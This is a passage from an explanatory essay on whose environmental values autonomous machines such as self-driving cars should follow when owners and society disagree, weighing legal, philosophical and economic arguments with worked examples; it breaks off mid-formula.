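# Whose values should an autonomous machine follow when its owner and society disagree about the environment?

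## What is the conflict between an owner's values and society's?

An autonomous machine, such as a self-driving car, a smart thermostat or an AI assistant that shops for its user, chooses among actions without being told each time what to do. It acts for its owner, but many of its choices have drawbacks for other people. Driving faster, for example, burns more fuel, and the carbon dioxide (CO2) from the exhaust warms the climate for everyone. Owners differ in how much they care about this, and societies have their own expectations, only some of which are law. When the owner's wishes and society's expectations call for different actions, somebody has to decide which the machine follows.

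Most of the choices at issue are small. A car picks a speed and a route, runs the air conditioning hard or gently, and idles at a red light or cuts the engine. An electric car can start charging as soon as it is plugged in or wait until the grid is cleaner. A thermostat keeps an empty house warm or lets it cool. A shopping assistant can rank products by price or by carbon footprint. People used to make these choices themselves, mostly without thinking and not very consistently, but a machine needs a rule in advance and will apply it every time.

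### Anna, Ben and a 20 km trip

Anna and Ben own identical self-driving petrol cars and make the same 20 km trip. The cars can drive it in three lawful ways. The figures are invented.

| Driving style | Time | CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 minutes | 3.0 kg |
| Medium | 23 minutes | 2.5 kg |
| Slow | 28 minutes | 2.2 kg |

Anna cares a lot about emissions and Ben cares very little. If each car follows its owner's values, Anna's drives slowly and Ben's drives fast. Ben's car takes 8 minutes less per trip but emits 0.8 kg more CO2. Over 500 trips a year, the difference is about 67 hours and 400 kg of CO2.

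Going from fast to medium adds 3 minutes and saves 0.5 kg of CO2, or 6 minutes for each kilogram. Going from medium to slow adds another 5 minutes and saves only 0.3 kg, or nearly 17 minutes for each kilogram. So an owner who would give up less than 6 minutes to avoid a kilogram of CO2 does best with the fast style, one who would give up more than 17 does best with the slow style, and anyone in between does best with medium. In these terms, Anna and Ben disagree only about how much time they would give up to avoid a kilogram of CO2.

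Ben alone gains the 8 minutes, while the harm from his extra 0.8 kg is spread over the whole world, so he bears almost none of it. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people who did not make the choice an externality. Anna's slow driving creates a beneficial one, because she gives up 8 minutes and nearly all the good this does goes to strangers, including Ben.

### Machines, owners and what they want

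Autonomy comes in degrees. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni (2017) say that a hammer has none, a simple satellite navigator that computes the shortest route has a little, and a navigator that reroutes around an accident has more. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, uses the word only for systems that work with little or no human intervention. Neither account implies that a machine has a will. A robot vacuum cleaner adapts to the furniture, but it cannot decline the job on moral grounds, a contrast that Etzioni and Etzioni take from the military ethicist George Lucas. The values in dispute therefore all belong to people: the owner, everyone else, and the manufacturer who writes the software.

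A machine can be autonomous in this sense while a person watches over it. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, describes a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention at all times but sets the car's speed itself, within a profile the driver picks. The owner has even less to do in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla has invited selected customers to order it for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software, according to Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers*. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that the first sales are due in December 2026, that the car will work only in certain zones, and that the US road safety regulator is investigating how Tesla determined that it is street-legal. An owner who wants the car to drive more gently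 can use only the settings Tesla provides.

"Owner" here means the person the machine acts for, even if that person does not legally own it. In a robotaxi, for example, the passenger who gives the destination counts as the owner, although a company legally owns the car.

What an owner wants can mean a preference, which is what they would choose among given options, or a value, which is what they hold to be good or right, whether or not their choices show it. Anna may take the fast style one morning because she is late for a hospital appointment, even though her view of emissions has not changed. Ben may go slowly when his sister is in the car because she disapproves of his driving. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences inferred from behaviour combine impulse, addiction, social pressure and real values without distinguishing between them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024),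 in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, some of which may have no common measure. If they are right, the single number of minutes per kilogram is a simplification even for Anna, who may think that wasting fuel is wrong without having in mind how many minutes saving a kilogram is worth.

A shared norm is a standard that a society expects its members to meet, whether or not it is written into law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social pressure keeps in place. They cover theft, promises and how close to stand to someone in conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), legal scholars have recommended norms as an efficient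 alternative to legal rules for dealing with externalities, because norms can make a person feel some of the harm that would otherwise fall only on others. If Ben's neighbours frown at his driving, he bears some of the harm it causes, in the form of embarrassment.

In Sifakis's design, norms determine which actions are permitted, required or prohibited, and a "value system" ranks the actions by their costs, benefits and risks. The self-driving car he describes puts safety first and then weighs comfort and efficiency according to the passenger's preferences. The interests of people outside the car affect its decisions through safety and the norms. If no norm covers emissions, the speed of Ben's car depends on how he weighs comfort and efficiency.

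Some owners express no wish at all. Their machines run on the default, which is what a machine does if nobody changes its settings. Etzioni and Etzioni cite studies of retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology which find that most people leave the default alone, so the manufacturer decides how a great many machines behave. Suppose the manufacturer ships both cars on the slow setting and Ben never opens the menu. His car then emits 2.2 kg per trip, as Anna's does, but that isn't evidence of his values. Tesla's manual lists five speed profiles, named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and the default is Sloth, which drives at or below the speed limit. The names of the settings also influence what people choose. In a journalist's test, reported in Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, only Sloth stayed within the limit, and Standard,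 which sounds like the recommended choice, exceeded it by enough to earn a ticket.

### Law, custom and other owners

"The owner against society" can describe three different disputes, and an argument that settles one of them may be useless for another.

In the first, the owner is at odds with the law. Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric-vehicle site Electrek, got a speeding ticket in July 2026. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), he writes that his car, in the Standard profile, drove at up to 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Quebec less than two minutes after he switched the system on. He accepts that the driver remains responsible and says he will pay the fine. The law was clear, but people dispute whether a machine should ever break the law on its owner's behalf, and who is responsible when it does. The same questions arise when the owner is a company.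 In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the record lists no crashes. The regulator has not yet granted or denied the request.

On Lambert's road, the customary speed also differed from the legal limit, and his own preference differed from both. The limit was 50 km/h, but he writes that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 while the traffic flows at 60, and that police in Quebec generally tolerate 10 to 20 km/h over the limit. An earlier version of the software let him choose his own margin, and he would have set it at 15, for a speed of 65. The car was doing 78. A car that followed "society" could have aimed for either the legal limit or the customary speed of perhaps 60.

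Environmental norms are often unwritten. Parents may think badly of a driver who lets the engine run outside a school, even where no ordinance forbids it. Custom can also work against the environment. Anna's slow driving style averages about 43 km/h, and on a road where everyone else does 60, cars will queue behind her and some drivers will hoot. Designers who want a machine to respect such norms have no written rules to give it, and the norms vary from place to place. Disapproval usually enforces these norms, but it works less well when a machine is acting. Neighbours who see an idling car cannot tell whether its owner chose that setting or never found the menu to change it, and the owner may not know the car was idling.

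Anna's quarrel with Ben is a conflict between two owners, with no law or custom involved, if we suppose that their society has no settled expectation about driving styles. Anna can complain that Ben's extra 0.8 kg goes into the same air and cancels exactly what she saved by driving slowly. Ben can complain, if everyone's car must go slowly, that he loses 8 minutes a trip to a value he does not hold. Anna is one citizen, as Ben is, so her view is not society's even though it concerns the common good. Even a majority on her side would not amount to a shared norm, which exists only once people expect certain conduct of one another and disapprove when it is missing. Such disputes do change kind over time. Ben would face a norm if enough people came to disapprove of fast driving, and a law if a legislature then capped emissions per kilometre.

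### Principles programmed in, behaviour learned

Machine ethics, which studies how to build machines that act morally, was the first academic field to take up such questions. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) provided the field's basic classification of approaches into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid.

A top-down designer programs in a general principle and leaves the machine to work out what it implies. The principle might be the Ten Commandments, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, Kant's categorical imperative or the utilitarian rule of doing the most good overall. In Ben's car, a utilitarian program would compare his 8 minutes with the harm that 0.8 kg of CO2 does to everyone else. To do so, it would need an exchange rate between the two, and Anna and Ben disagree about that rate. A different principle, such as a rule against imposing harm on people who have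 not consented to it, would favour the slow style or perhaps not driving at all, while a rule that respects each person's lawful choices would let Ben drive fast. Etzioni and Etzioni regard the top-down approach as highly implausible because every moral philosophy leads at some point to results that many people reject, and its own adherents dispute how to apply it.

A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn from examples of what people do or judge. This works well for the mechanics of driving. Etzioni and Etzioni mention a car from the chip maker NVIDIA that drove on its own after training on only 72 hours of human driving. Researchers have also tried the method on morality. Delphi, a program that learned from people's judgments of everyday situations, is bottom-up partly because, as *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explains, humanity has reached no consensus on general moral principles.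 The standard objection is that watching people teaches a machine "what is common", in the words of Etzioni and Etzioni, and what is common on the road includes speeding and tailgating. The objection is weaker against Delphi, which learned from judgments, because people often condemn what they themselves do. But people's judgments differ too. If ninety drivers in a hundred see nothing wrong with the fast style, a machine that learns from all hundred will adopt Ben's view over Anna's.

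Hybr systems have both difficulties. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a hybrid that starts with a set of rules or values and modifies them as it operates. Tesla's speed control combines similar elements, though nobody designed it as a moral system. According to the manual, the car uses the posted limit, the speed of the vehicles around it, historical data from other Teslas and the owner's chosen profile. The manual does not give their relative weight, which was what mattered on Lambert's road.

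Top-down and bottom-up approaches answer the engineering question of how to put values into a machine. Where those values should come from is a separate question. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, comes close to saying this. It notes that an earlier classification included the question of whether different machines may have different moral premises, and it calls this an orthogonal dimension that does not fit the existing scheme. The Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, introduced a talk by Wendell Wallach, one of the three people who first distinguished top-down from bottom-up approaches, by asking more directly, "whose ethics, whose values, are going to be brought in?"

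Either method can serve the owner or society. An engineer can program Anna's car with her own principles or with a rule that parliament has passed. A learning system can learn from Ben's trips alone or from the whole country's. Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot" that would learn from the individual, inferring an owner's moral preferences from data and instructing the owner's machines to follow them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have machines follow standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by all the relevant stakeholders, and they reject following either a single user's preferences or the sum of everybody's. Anna and Ben are both stakeholders, so they would bring their current disagreement to the negotiation.

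## Can the law settle shared questions and leave the rest to owners?

Legislatures already exist to settle disagreements like Anna and Ben's. Etzioni and Etzioni propose that every machine do what the law requires, whoever owns it, and follow its owner's preferences where the law leaves a matter open. A car would stop fully at a stop sign even if its owner thinks stop signs are silly, but it would pick up a hitchhiker only if its owner would. Engineers would then have little need to give the machine a moral theory, because people have already made the moral decisions, some together through legislatures and courts and the rest individually.

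The scheme has practical advantages. A statute is public, courts can interpret it, and voters can remove the people who wrote it. The scheme also addresses the worry about badly behaved owners. Suppose an ethics bot learns that its owner habitually speeds past schools and tells the car to do the same. Etzioni and Etzioni answer that owners don't get to choose the speed in a school zone, so their habits are irrelevant. They would take cars that break the law off the road and hold owners, programmers and manufacturers liable for any harm.

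What counts as the law is less clear. Etzioni and Etzioni remark that societies change what they regulate by adjusting enforcement as well as by passing laws. According to Lambert, Quebec police tolerate driving 10 to 20 km/h over the limit. If Etzioni and Etzioni are right, the police have in effect raised the limit, and a car told to obey the law on Lambert's road could defensibly drive at either 50 or 65 km/h.

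### Pollution on both sides of the line

Society settles some environmental choices and leaves others to individuals. Etzioni and Etzioni list polluting among the things that society does not leave to individual judgment, alongside speeding, tailgating and throwing rubbish out of the window. But they let individuals decide whether to buy environmentally friendly petrol or the cheapest, and whether to buy a car that pollutes less. Running the air conditioning only in hot weather and switching off the engine at stops are also personal choices, and an ethics bot would do both for an owner who cared about the environment.

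All of these choices affect what comes out of the same exhaust pipe, and the owner doesn't get to make all of them only because legislators have made rules about some. Switching off an idling engine is a legal duty in a town with an ordinance against idling, and a matter of taste a kilometre outside it. The scheme is consistent, since it sorts choices by whether a law covers them rather than by subject. But it gives no general answer to whether "the environment" belongs to society or to the owner, and the answer for Ben's car may change at a municipal boundary.

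Etzioni and Etzioni concede that a fair number of decisions mix law and personal choice. The law requires cars to yield to pedestrians in many circumstances, but a car acting for a considerate owner should leave them more room than the law demands. Emissions could work the same way. Suppose a legislature capped the 20 km trip at 2.8 kg of CO2. The fast style, at 3.0 kg, would become illegal, but owners could still choose between medium and slow. The cap would set a minimum standard, and owners could do better by emitting less. Anna could drive as slowly as before. Ben would lose 3 minutes a trip, and Anna would still have to put up with his driving at medium.

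### Why legislators leave things alone

No legislature has set a limit on the trip, so under the scheme Ben may drive fast. Etzioni and Etzioni's reason is that society leaves to individuals only the decisions it has ruled, "rightly or wrongly", not to be significantly harmful.

Those three words suggest a claim about authority more than a claim about harm. On this reading, legislators may be wrong about how much damage exhaust does, but they are the people entitled to decide, and neither Anna nor a car company may overrule them. This is a respectable argument, since people accept plenty of laws they think unwise because they accept how the laws were made. But it requires that somebody considered the matter and decided to leave it alone, and the absence of a law is poor evidence of that. Legislators may not have got round to it, or industry lobbying may have stopped them. They may also agree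 that some conduct is harmful but decline to ban it because catching offenders would cost too much.

Legislators may also think other methods work better than regulation. In *Individual Carbon Emissions*, Vandenbergh, Barkenbus and Gilligan estimate that individuals and households produce roughly 30 to 40 percent of US greenhouse gas emissions, and argue that large, prompt cuts are possible without relying mainly on regulation. A legislator persuaded by this argument would leave household emissions largely unregulated while still considering them a serious problem.

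A US policy change in 2026 tested the Etzionis' reason. In 2009 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had concluded that six greenhouse gases, including CO2, threaten human health. This "endangerment finding" triggered a legal duty to regulate the gases (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*), and the agency based its emission rules for new vehicles on it (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Act*). On February 12, 2026, the agency revoked the finding and with it all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It said the move "restores consumer choice" (EPA, 2026). In the Etzionis' terms, vehicle greenhouse gas emissions had changed from a collective question to a personal one.

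The Environmental Protection Agency repealed its endangerment finding on legal grounds and did not find exhaust harmless. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*, the agency relied on the argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and the final rule left out a government report arguing that the dangers were overstated. Although President Trump called climate change "a giant scam" at the announcement, *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that the agency had deleted the sections of the rule claiming that climate science exaggerates the dangers. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program expects the agency to withdraw its rules for other sectors, which rest on similar findings, so it may soon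 stop regulating other sources without having found them harmless either.

The abolished standards applied to the vehicles that manufacturers sold, not to how people drove them, so Ben was free to choose his driving style both before and after the repeal. No rule covers driving style, probably because traffic law was written for human drivers, and a legal limit on how hard a person may accelerate on the way to work would be nearly impossible to enforce. In a self-driving car, the same limit would take a few lines of software, and an inspector could check compliance from the car's records, though this would give the owner less privacy. If legislators left driving style alone because they couldn't police it, that reason no longer applies once machines do the driving. The lack of a rule can't be taken as their judgment about self-driving cars, which they had never considered.

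The authority argument is also weaker when the people harmed had no say in the law. A town can decide how much noise its residents will tolerate from one another, but CO2 from a car in Ohio spreads through the whole atmosphere. Broome, in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, expects most of the resulting deaths to occur in poor countries, and many of the victims have not been born. When a rich country's legislature leaves exhaust unregulated, it decides for people who had no vote, so "society has decided" is a weaker answer to them than it would be to Ben's neighbours.

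### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill proposed a different boundary in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may force a person to do something, or to stop, only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. For Mill, the line between collective and personal matters depends on harm, whether or not a law exists. If Ben's driving harms other people, it isn't purely private even where it is legal, and if it harms nobody, a law against it would be an overreach. Etzioni and Etzioni in effect assume that legislators have already applied a similar test and that existing laws reflect the results.

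Mill meant the principle to restrain public opinion as well as the law, so if fast driving harms nobody, Ben's neighbours may argue with him about it but should not punish him with their disapproval. Mill also thought that harm makes interference permissible, but not required. For example, someone who wins a competitive examination harms the other candidates, but Mill would leave the winner alone because society is better off with competition.

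Greenhouse gases harm others, but Mill's harm principle is hard to apply to one person's emissions. The University of Nottingham's *Harm and climate change part 1* (2013) describes a hypothetical activity that forces people out of their homes, makes necessities more expensive, raises the risk of illness and deprives people of opportunities. Mill's principle would justify the state in preventing such an activity, and many people's ways of life together have exactly these effects through climate change. Mill's easiest cases, however, are those in which one person injures another. Ben will never meet the people his exhaust affects, nobody can trace an injury to one of his trips, and there would be no injury without the emissions of billions of other people. If his extra half kilogram harms nobody, the harm principle might seem to protect him.

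### Does half a kilogram harm anyone?

In the best-known argument against an individual duty to reduce emissions, *It's Not My Fault*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) examines the moral principles that might create such a duty and finds none that does. His example is driving a gas-guzzling SUV purely for fun. He argues that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, because the warming will happen if he stays at home and would not happen if he alone drove. He compares adding his exhaust to the atmosphere to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

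Sinnott-Armstrong recognizes that an act can cause harm without being either necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth who joins in is a cause of the death, although the car would have gone over anyway. He explains that this is because the sixth person intends harm and does something unusual, whereas someone out for a Sunday drive does neither.

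Neither condition looks secure. A set of course notes on *It's Not My Fault* objects that someone who helped push the car for exercise, knowing that a person was inside, would also be responsible. Ben likewise drives fast to save time, but he knows where the exhaust goes. The notes add that slave owners wronged their slaves even when owning slaves was usual. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that owning a slave is enough by itself to cause harm, so it doesn't matter how usual it is. The case of the person who pushes for exercise is harder for him to answer.

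Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* places the main duty to act on climate change on governments and gives individuals the duty of making governments do their job. If a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to repair it. A citizen should press the government to act, but has no duty to fill a crack personally. He even suggests that it is better to enjoy the Sunday drive while campaigning to make it illegal than to stay at home and do nothing. Even if wasteful driving ought to be illegal, it isn't necessarily wrong while it remains legal, just as someone who favours a higher petrol tax need not pay the extra before it becomes law.

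This is a better defence of dividing questions between law and owners than the Etzionis' own, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that unregulated conduct is harmless. It holds that law is the right instrument because only governments can solve the problem, and that individuals are free until governments act. Ben may drive fast, but in return he ought to support the law that would stop him. A further worry, raised in the course notes, is that the argument may excuse him from this as well. One letter to a member of parliament changes the climate about as little as one drive, so if making no difference excuses driving, it seems to excuse staying out of politics too. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, later defended the position for "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas emitted solely for enjoyment.

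In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that an act can be wrong even if it almost certainly makes no difference. He is defending consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. In one of his examples, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but every 25th prompts an order for another 25. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of a purchase is that one chicken suffers, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

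In general, suppose *n* people perform some act, the acts bring a total benefit *g* that is spread evenly among them, and one of the acts, nobody knows which, triggers a total harm *B*. The expected value of a single act is

(1/*n*) × (*g*/*n* − *B*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*g*/*n*) = (*g* − *B*)/*n*

The first term is the small chance of being the person who triggers the harm, and the second is the large chance of only collecting the benefit. The total is negative whenever *B* is larger than *g*. So if everyone's acts together do more harm than good, each act does more harm than good on average, and a consequentialist can condemn it.

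The result equals each person's share of the harm, *B*/*n*, less their share of the benefit. Kagan nevertheless rejects simply dividing the harm by the number of people, because he thinks what counts is the difference one's own act makes or might make. Suppose five rescuers save 25 lives when four rescuers would have been enough. If we credit each rescuer with an equal share of five lives, the fifth should stay, even though they aren't needed and could leave to save someone else who will otherwise die.

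His argument works only if some act can trigger the harm. If each act makes only an imperceptible difference and none crosses a threshold, the chance of doing harm is zero, and he says such cases need another argument. The chance of triggering a change must also be in proportion to the size of that change. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this kind of response fails. It might fail, for example, if the butcher routinely throws away a few unsold chickens and rounds his orders by habit. One more purchase may then have much less than a 1 in 25 chance of changing an order, and the expected effect would fall well below one chicken.

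The atmosphere has no equivalent of the butcher, which helps the case against Ben. According to Broome, cancelling a trip that would emit a tonne might prevent a hurricane a century from now or steer one onto a worse track, and nobody will ever know which. But climate, which is weather averaged over a long period, is much more predictable than weather, and repeated simulations clearly show that lower emissions now lead to lower average temperatures later. The expected harm of a tonne therefore doesn't depend on finding the tonne that triggered a disaster. In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) calls philosophers who deny that a person's emissions do any harm "individual denialists", and replies that those emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm.

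*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* objects, among other things, that Broome's argument "overgenerates", or proves too much. Boiling more water than one needs for tea also does some expected harm, and hardly anyone thinks that seriously wrong. This is a good reason not to call every emission wrong, but it doesn't justify setting the expected harm at zero, since one can accept that a kettle does a minute amount of harm and still think the tea is worth it. The useful questions about Ben are how much harm half a kilogram does and whether 3 minutes are worth it.

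### What a tonne costs

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt tried to estimate the harm done by one person's emissions, hoping to counter the habit of playing them down. *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (Kawall 2011) reports that Nolt assumed two billion people will suffer or die in the coming thousand years. He put an average American's share of the responsibility at one part in two billion, which he counted as one person harmed or killed. Kagan distrusts this kind of calculation, which assigns each person a share of a total, but the result would equal the expected harm if each tonne did about as much damage as any other. The estimate also combines suffering with death, so it is hard to compare with a figure as specific as 3 minutes.

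Economists use a finer measure, the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more tonne of CO2, in money. They model how emissions change the climate and how that affects people and economies. They then price the effects, giving less weight to those far in the future, and average over the uncertain outcomes. Broome cites an estimate of $185 a tonne by Resources for the Future, a research institute, with about half of that coming from deaths. He doubts the way economists price deaths, so he also worked backwards from another study's published results to estimate roughly how much time is lost. He found that a tonne shortens people's lives by about 4 hours in all. The 4 hours are an average over everybody in the world, and no particular person loses them. A typical European, who emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime, shortens other lives by about three months and does over $100,000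 of damage.

The table uses these figures to compare the fast driving style with the medium one. The fast style saves 3 minutes and adds 0.5 kg of CO2 per trip.

| | Extra CO2 | Harm at $185 a tonne | Life lost at 4 hours a tonne | Owners' time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 0.5 kg | 9 cents | 7 seconds | 3 minutes |
| One car, 500 trips a year | 250 kg | $46 | 1 hour | 25 hours |
| A million such cars, one year | 250,000 tonnes | $46 million | 1 million hours, or 114 years | 25 million hours |

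On this account, Ben's trip takes 7 seconds from somebody's life, which is more than most people would guess. But if he values his time at $20 an hour, the 3 minutes he saves are worth a dollar to him, eleven times the 9 cents of harm. Under Kagan's formula, an act is wrong only when its harm exceeds its benefit, so a consequentialist who trusted these figures would let Ben drive fast. Anna, who gives up 8 minutes by driving slowly to prevent about 15 cents' worth of harm, does much more than the formula requires.

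Broome thinks that existing estimates of the cost per tonne are probably serious underestimates. They leave out animals and the small chance of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. A death in a poor country also generally counts for less than a death in a rich one, because the estimates are based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and poor people can pay less. The verdict on Ben would be reversed only if the true cost were above $2,000 a tonne. That is possible given what the estimates leave out, but it would take more than a modest correction.

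The comparison also leaves out who gains and who loses. Ben saves the 3 minutes, while strangers bear the 9 cents of damage. A thief isn't excused because he enjoys the money more than his victim would have, and someone who takes the harm principle seriously may say the same about Ben, even if the sums are tiny. This objection would be much weaker if Ben paid for the damage and the money went to the people harmed. A charge on emissions makes him pay and lets him choose his speed, but it doesn't itself compensate those people.

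### One setting in a million cars

The ratio of harm to benefit is the same in every row of the table. A million cars do a million times the damage of one and save a million times as many minutes, so copying the fast setting doesn't make any single trip worse. But copying it changes how many people are making the decision, which affects whether the choice is private.

Suppose first that a million owners each choose the fast driving style. Each owner's choice affects 250 kg of CO2 a year, as a human driver's choice to drive fast would. Each can still argue, as Sinnott-Armstrong does about the Sunday drive, that their own emissions don't cause climate harm. Together their choices add up to 250,000 tonnes a year, but the same was true of a million human drivers, and we didn't think of those drivers as having made a single decision together.

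Suppose the manufacturer ships the cars with the fast style as the default and the owners leave it alone, as most people do with defaults. The emissions are the same, but now a few people at the company have chosen all 250,000 tonnes, so they can't describe their choice as a matter of 9 cents. They can also undo it with a software update.

If Sinnott-Armstrong's argument excuses the Sunday driver, it seems to excuse the manufacturer as well, which is a reason to doubt the argument. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes of CO2 a year, so 250,000 tonnes are neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. The manufacturer intends no harm, and selling cars that drive briskly is not unusual. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that he defended only individuals and reasonable amounts, but he would then need to say where, between half a kilogram and 250,000 tonnes, an amount stops being reasonable.

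*Climate Harms* (2019) offers a way around the problem of tiny contributions. It questions arguments from the expected harm of one person's own activity and finds an argument from the harm that emitters do collectively stronger. The collective argument is hard to apply to everyone who burns fuel, because billions of people have no common decision to revise. It is easier to apply to a fleet of identical cars, because they run the same software, somebody knows how many there are, and a regulator who wants to reduce the harm can go to the one company that can change how all of them drive.

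So Ben's choice of the fast style for his own car is about as private as it was when he drove himself. The manufacturer's choice of a default for a million cars is not private in any ordinary sense, even if no law covers it and every owner can change it. The Etzionis divide decisions between the public and the owner, which leaves out the manufacturer's default, though it stands until the owner, or something like an ethics bot, changes it. If the manufacturer made medium the default, Ben could switch back to fast in a minute, and the million cars would emit up to 250,000 tonnes less a year, depending on how many other owners also switched back.

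## Can a machine learn an owner's environmental values from behaviour?

If owners make the choices that regulation leaves open, their machines need information about what they want, but most owners will never set their preferences in a menu. Etzioni and Etzioni propose an ethics bot that would learn these preferences by analysing many thousands of items of information about what a person has done, some public on the internet and some stored on the person's devices. They compare it to programs that infer shoppers' tastes to target advertisements, except that the bot would send its results to the owner's own machines.

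Suppose the bot finds that an owner buys recycled paper, drives a Prius hybrid, donates to the Sierra Club (an American environmental organisation), prefers local food and never buys Styrofoam cups. It infers that this person cares a lot about protecting the environment. It then instructs the person's self-driving car to refuel only with environmentally friendly petrol, limit the air conditioning and turn off the engine at stops.

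The ethics bot has no ethical theory and does not try to judge whether the owner is right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out in *Taking Principles Seriously* that observing what people prefer cannot by itself establish what is right, but the bot isn't meant to do that.

Owners could override the bot at any time, but the Etzionis would also let them bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. An owner who knows he loses his temper could have the bot refuse to let him take over the car in a rage, or mute the horn when he leans on it. Anna could lock her car into the slow style so that she can't give in whenever she is running a little late. But the lock can't bind her if she can override it at any time. If it holds on the morning of her hospital appointment, the car follows what she decided last month instead of what she wants now. She would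 have to list the exceptions herself, which is the sort of work the bot was supposed to save her.

Etzioni and Etzioni describe ethics bots as a research agenda, but they count Nest's smart thermostat, which more than a million people had already used, as a simple working example. The thermostat observes a household for a week to learn what temperatures the occupants like, and uses a motion sensor to detect whether anyone is home. It keeps to their preferences when they are in and saves energy when they are out. When Nest tried settings that were better for the environment and within two degrees of what people wanted, many people rejected them.

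The thermostat has a much easier task than the ethics bot. It learns from temperature choices and sets temperatures, so the reasons for those choices don't matter. Ben may keep his living room at 17 degrees because heating is expensive, because he likes thick jumpers or because he worries about the climate, and 17 degrees is the right setting in every case. The reason does matter when a bot uses the same evidence to decide how his car should drive. Liking thick jumpers is no reason to drive slowly, but worrying about the climate is, and saving money may be if petrol is expensive enough.

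### How much a Prius reveals

Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a probability, shows how much the reasons matter. Call owners green if they would put up with a good deal of inconvenience to cut emissions. Suppose 30 percent of owners are green, and that 20 percent of green owners buy a Prius but only 5 percent of the others do. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Among 1,000 owners, 300 are green and 60 of those buy a Prius, as do 35 of the other 700. The probability that a Prius buyer is green is therefore

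(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.63

The purchase has roughly doubled the probability, from 0.3. But a Prius also saves fuel, and people who care nothing for the climate may buy one for that reason. If 15 percent of the other owners do so, the result is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.36

The bot now learns almost nothing from the purchase. The two calculations differ only in how often other people buy the car for other reasons. A donation to the Sierra Club is better evidence, since the donor gets little in return. If 10 percent of green owners donate and only 0.5 percent of other owners do, a donation raises the probability that the owner is green from 0.3 to about 0.9.

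The weak clues in the thousands of items a bot reads can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Three independent purchases, each four times as common among green owners as among others, would raise the probability that an owner is green from 0.3 to 0.96. But purchases often come together. Someone who lives next to an organic supermarket may buy recycled paper, local vegetables and cardboard cups there because the shop stocks nothing else. A bot that treats these as three separate clues counts the shop's influence three times and overestimates the probability that the owner is green.

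Income misleads the bot in both directions. A rich owner can afford a new hybrid and four long-haul holidays a year, while a poor owner who worries about the climate may drive an old car that burns a lot of petrol because they can't afford a better one. Some people have no alternative at any price, such as a tenant who can't replace the landlord's boiler or a villager with no bus. Other behaviour is mostly habit. For *Why were you speeding?*, 25 regular drivers filmed one of their own drives and then discussed excerpts with researchers. They generally justified their speeding as usual, normal and safe. According to the European Commission's *Speed choice*, some speeding is also unintentional. A bot would therefore be wrong to treat such driving as a considered decision to emit more carbon in order to save time.

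Behaviour can also reflect other people's expectations, as when Ben drives gently because his sister is in the car. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested how well a program can separate the two. They used simulated people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or, by refusing, leaves both with nothing. Each simulated proposer followed the formula

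demand = *w* × (what its own values favour) + (1 − *w*) × (what others seem to expect)

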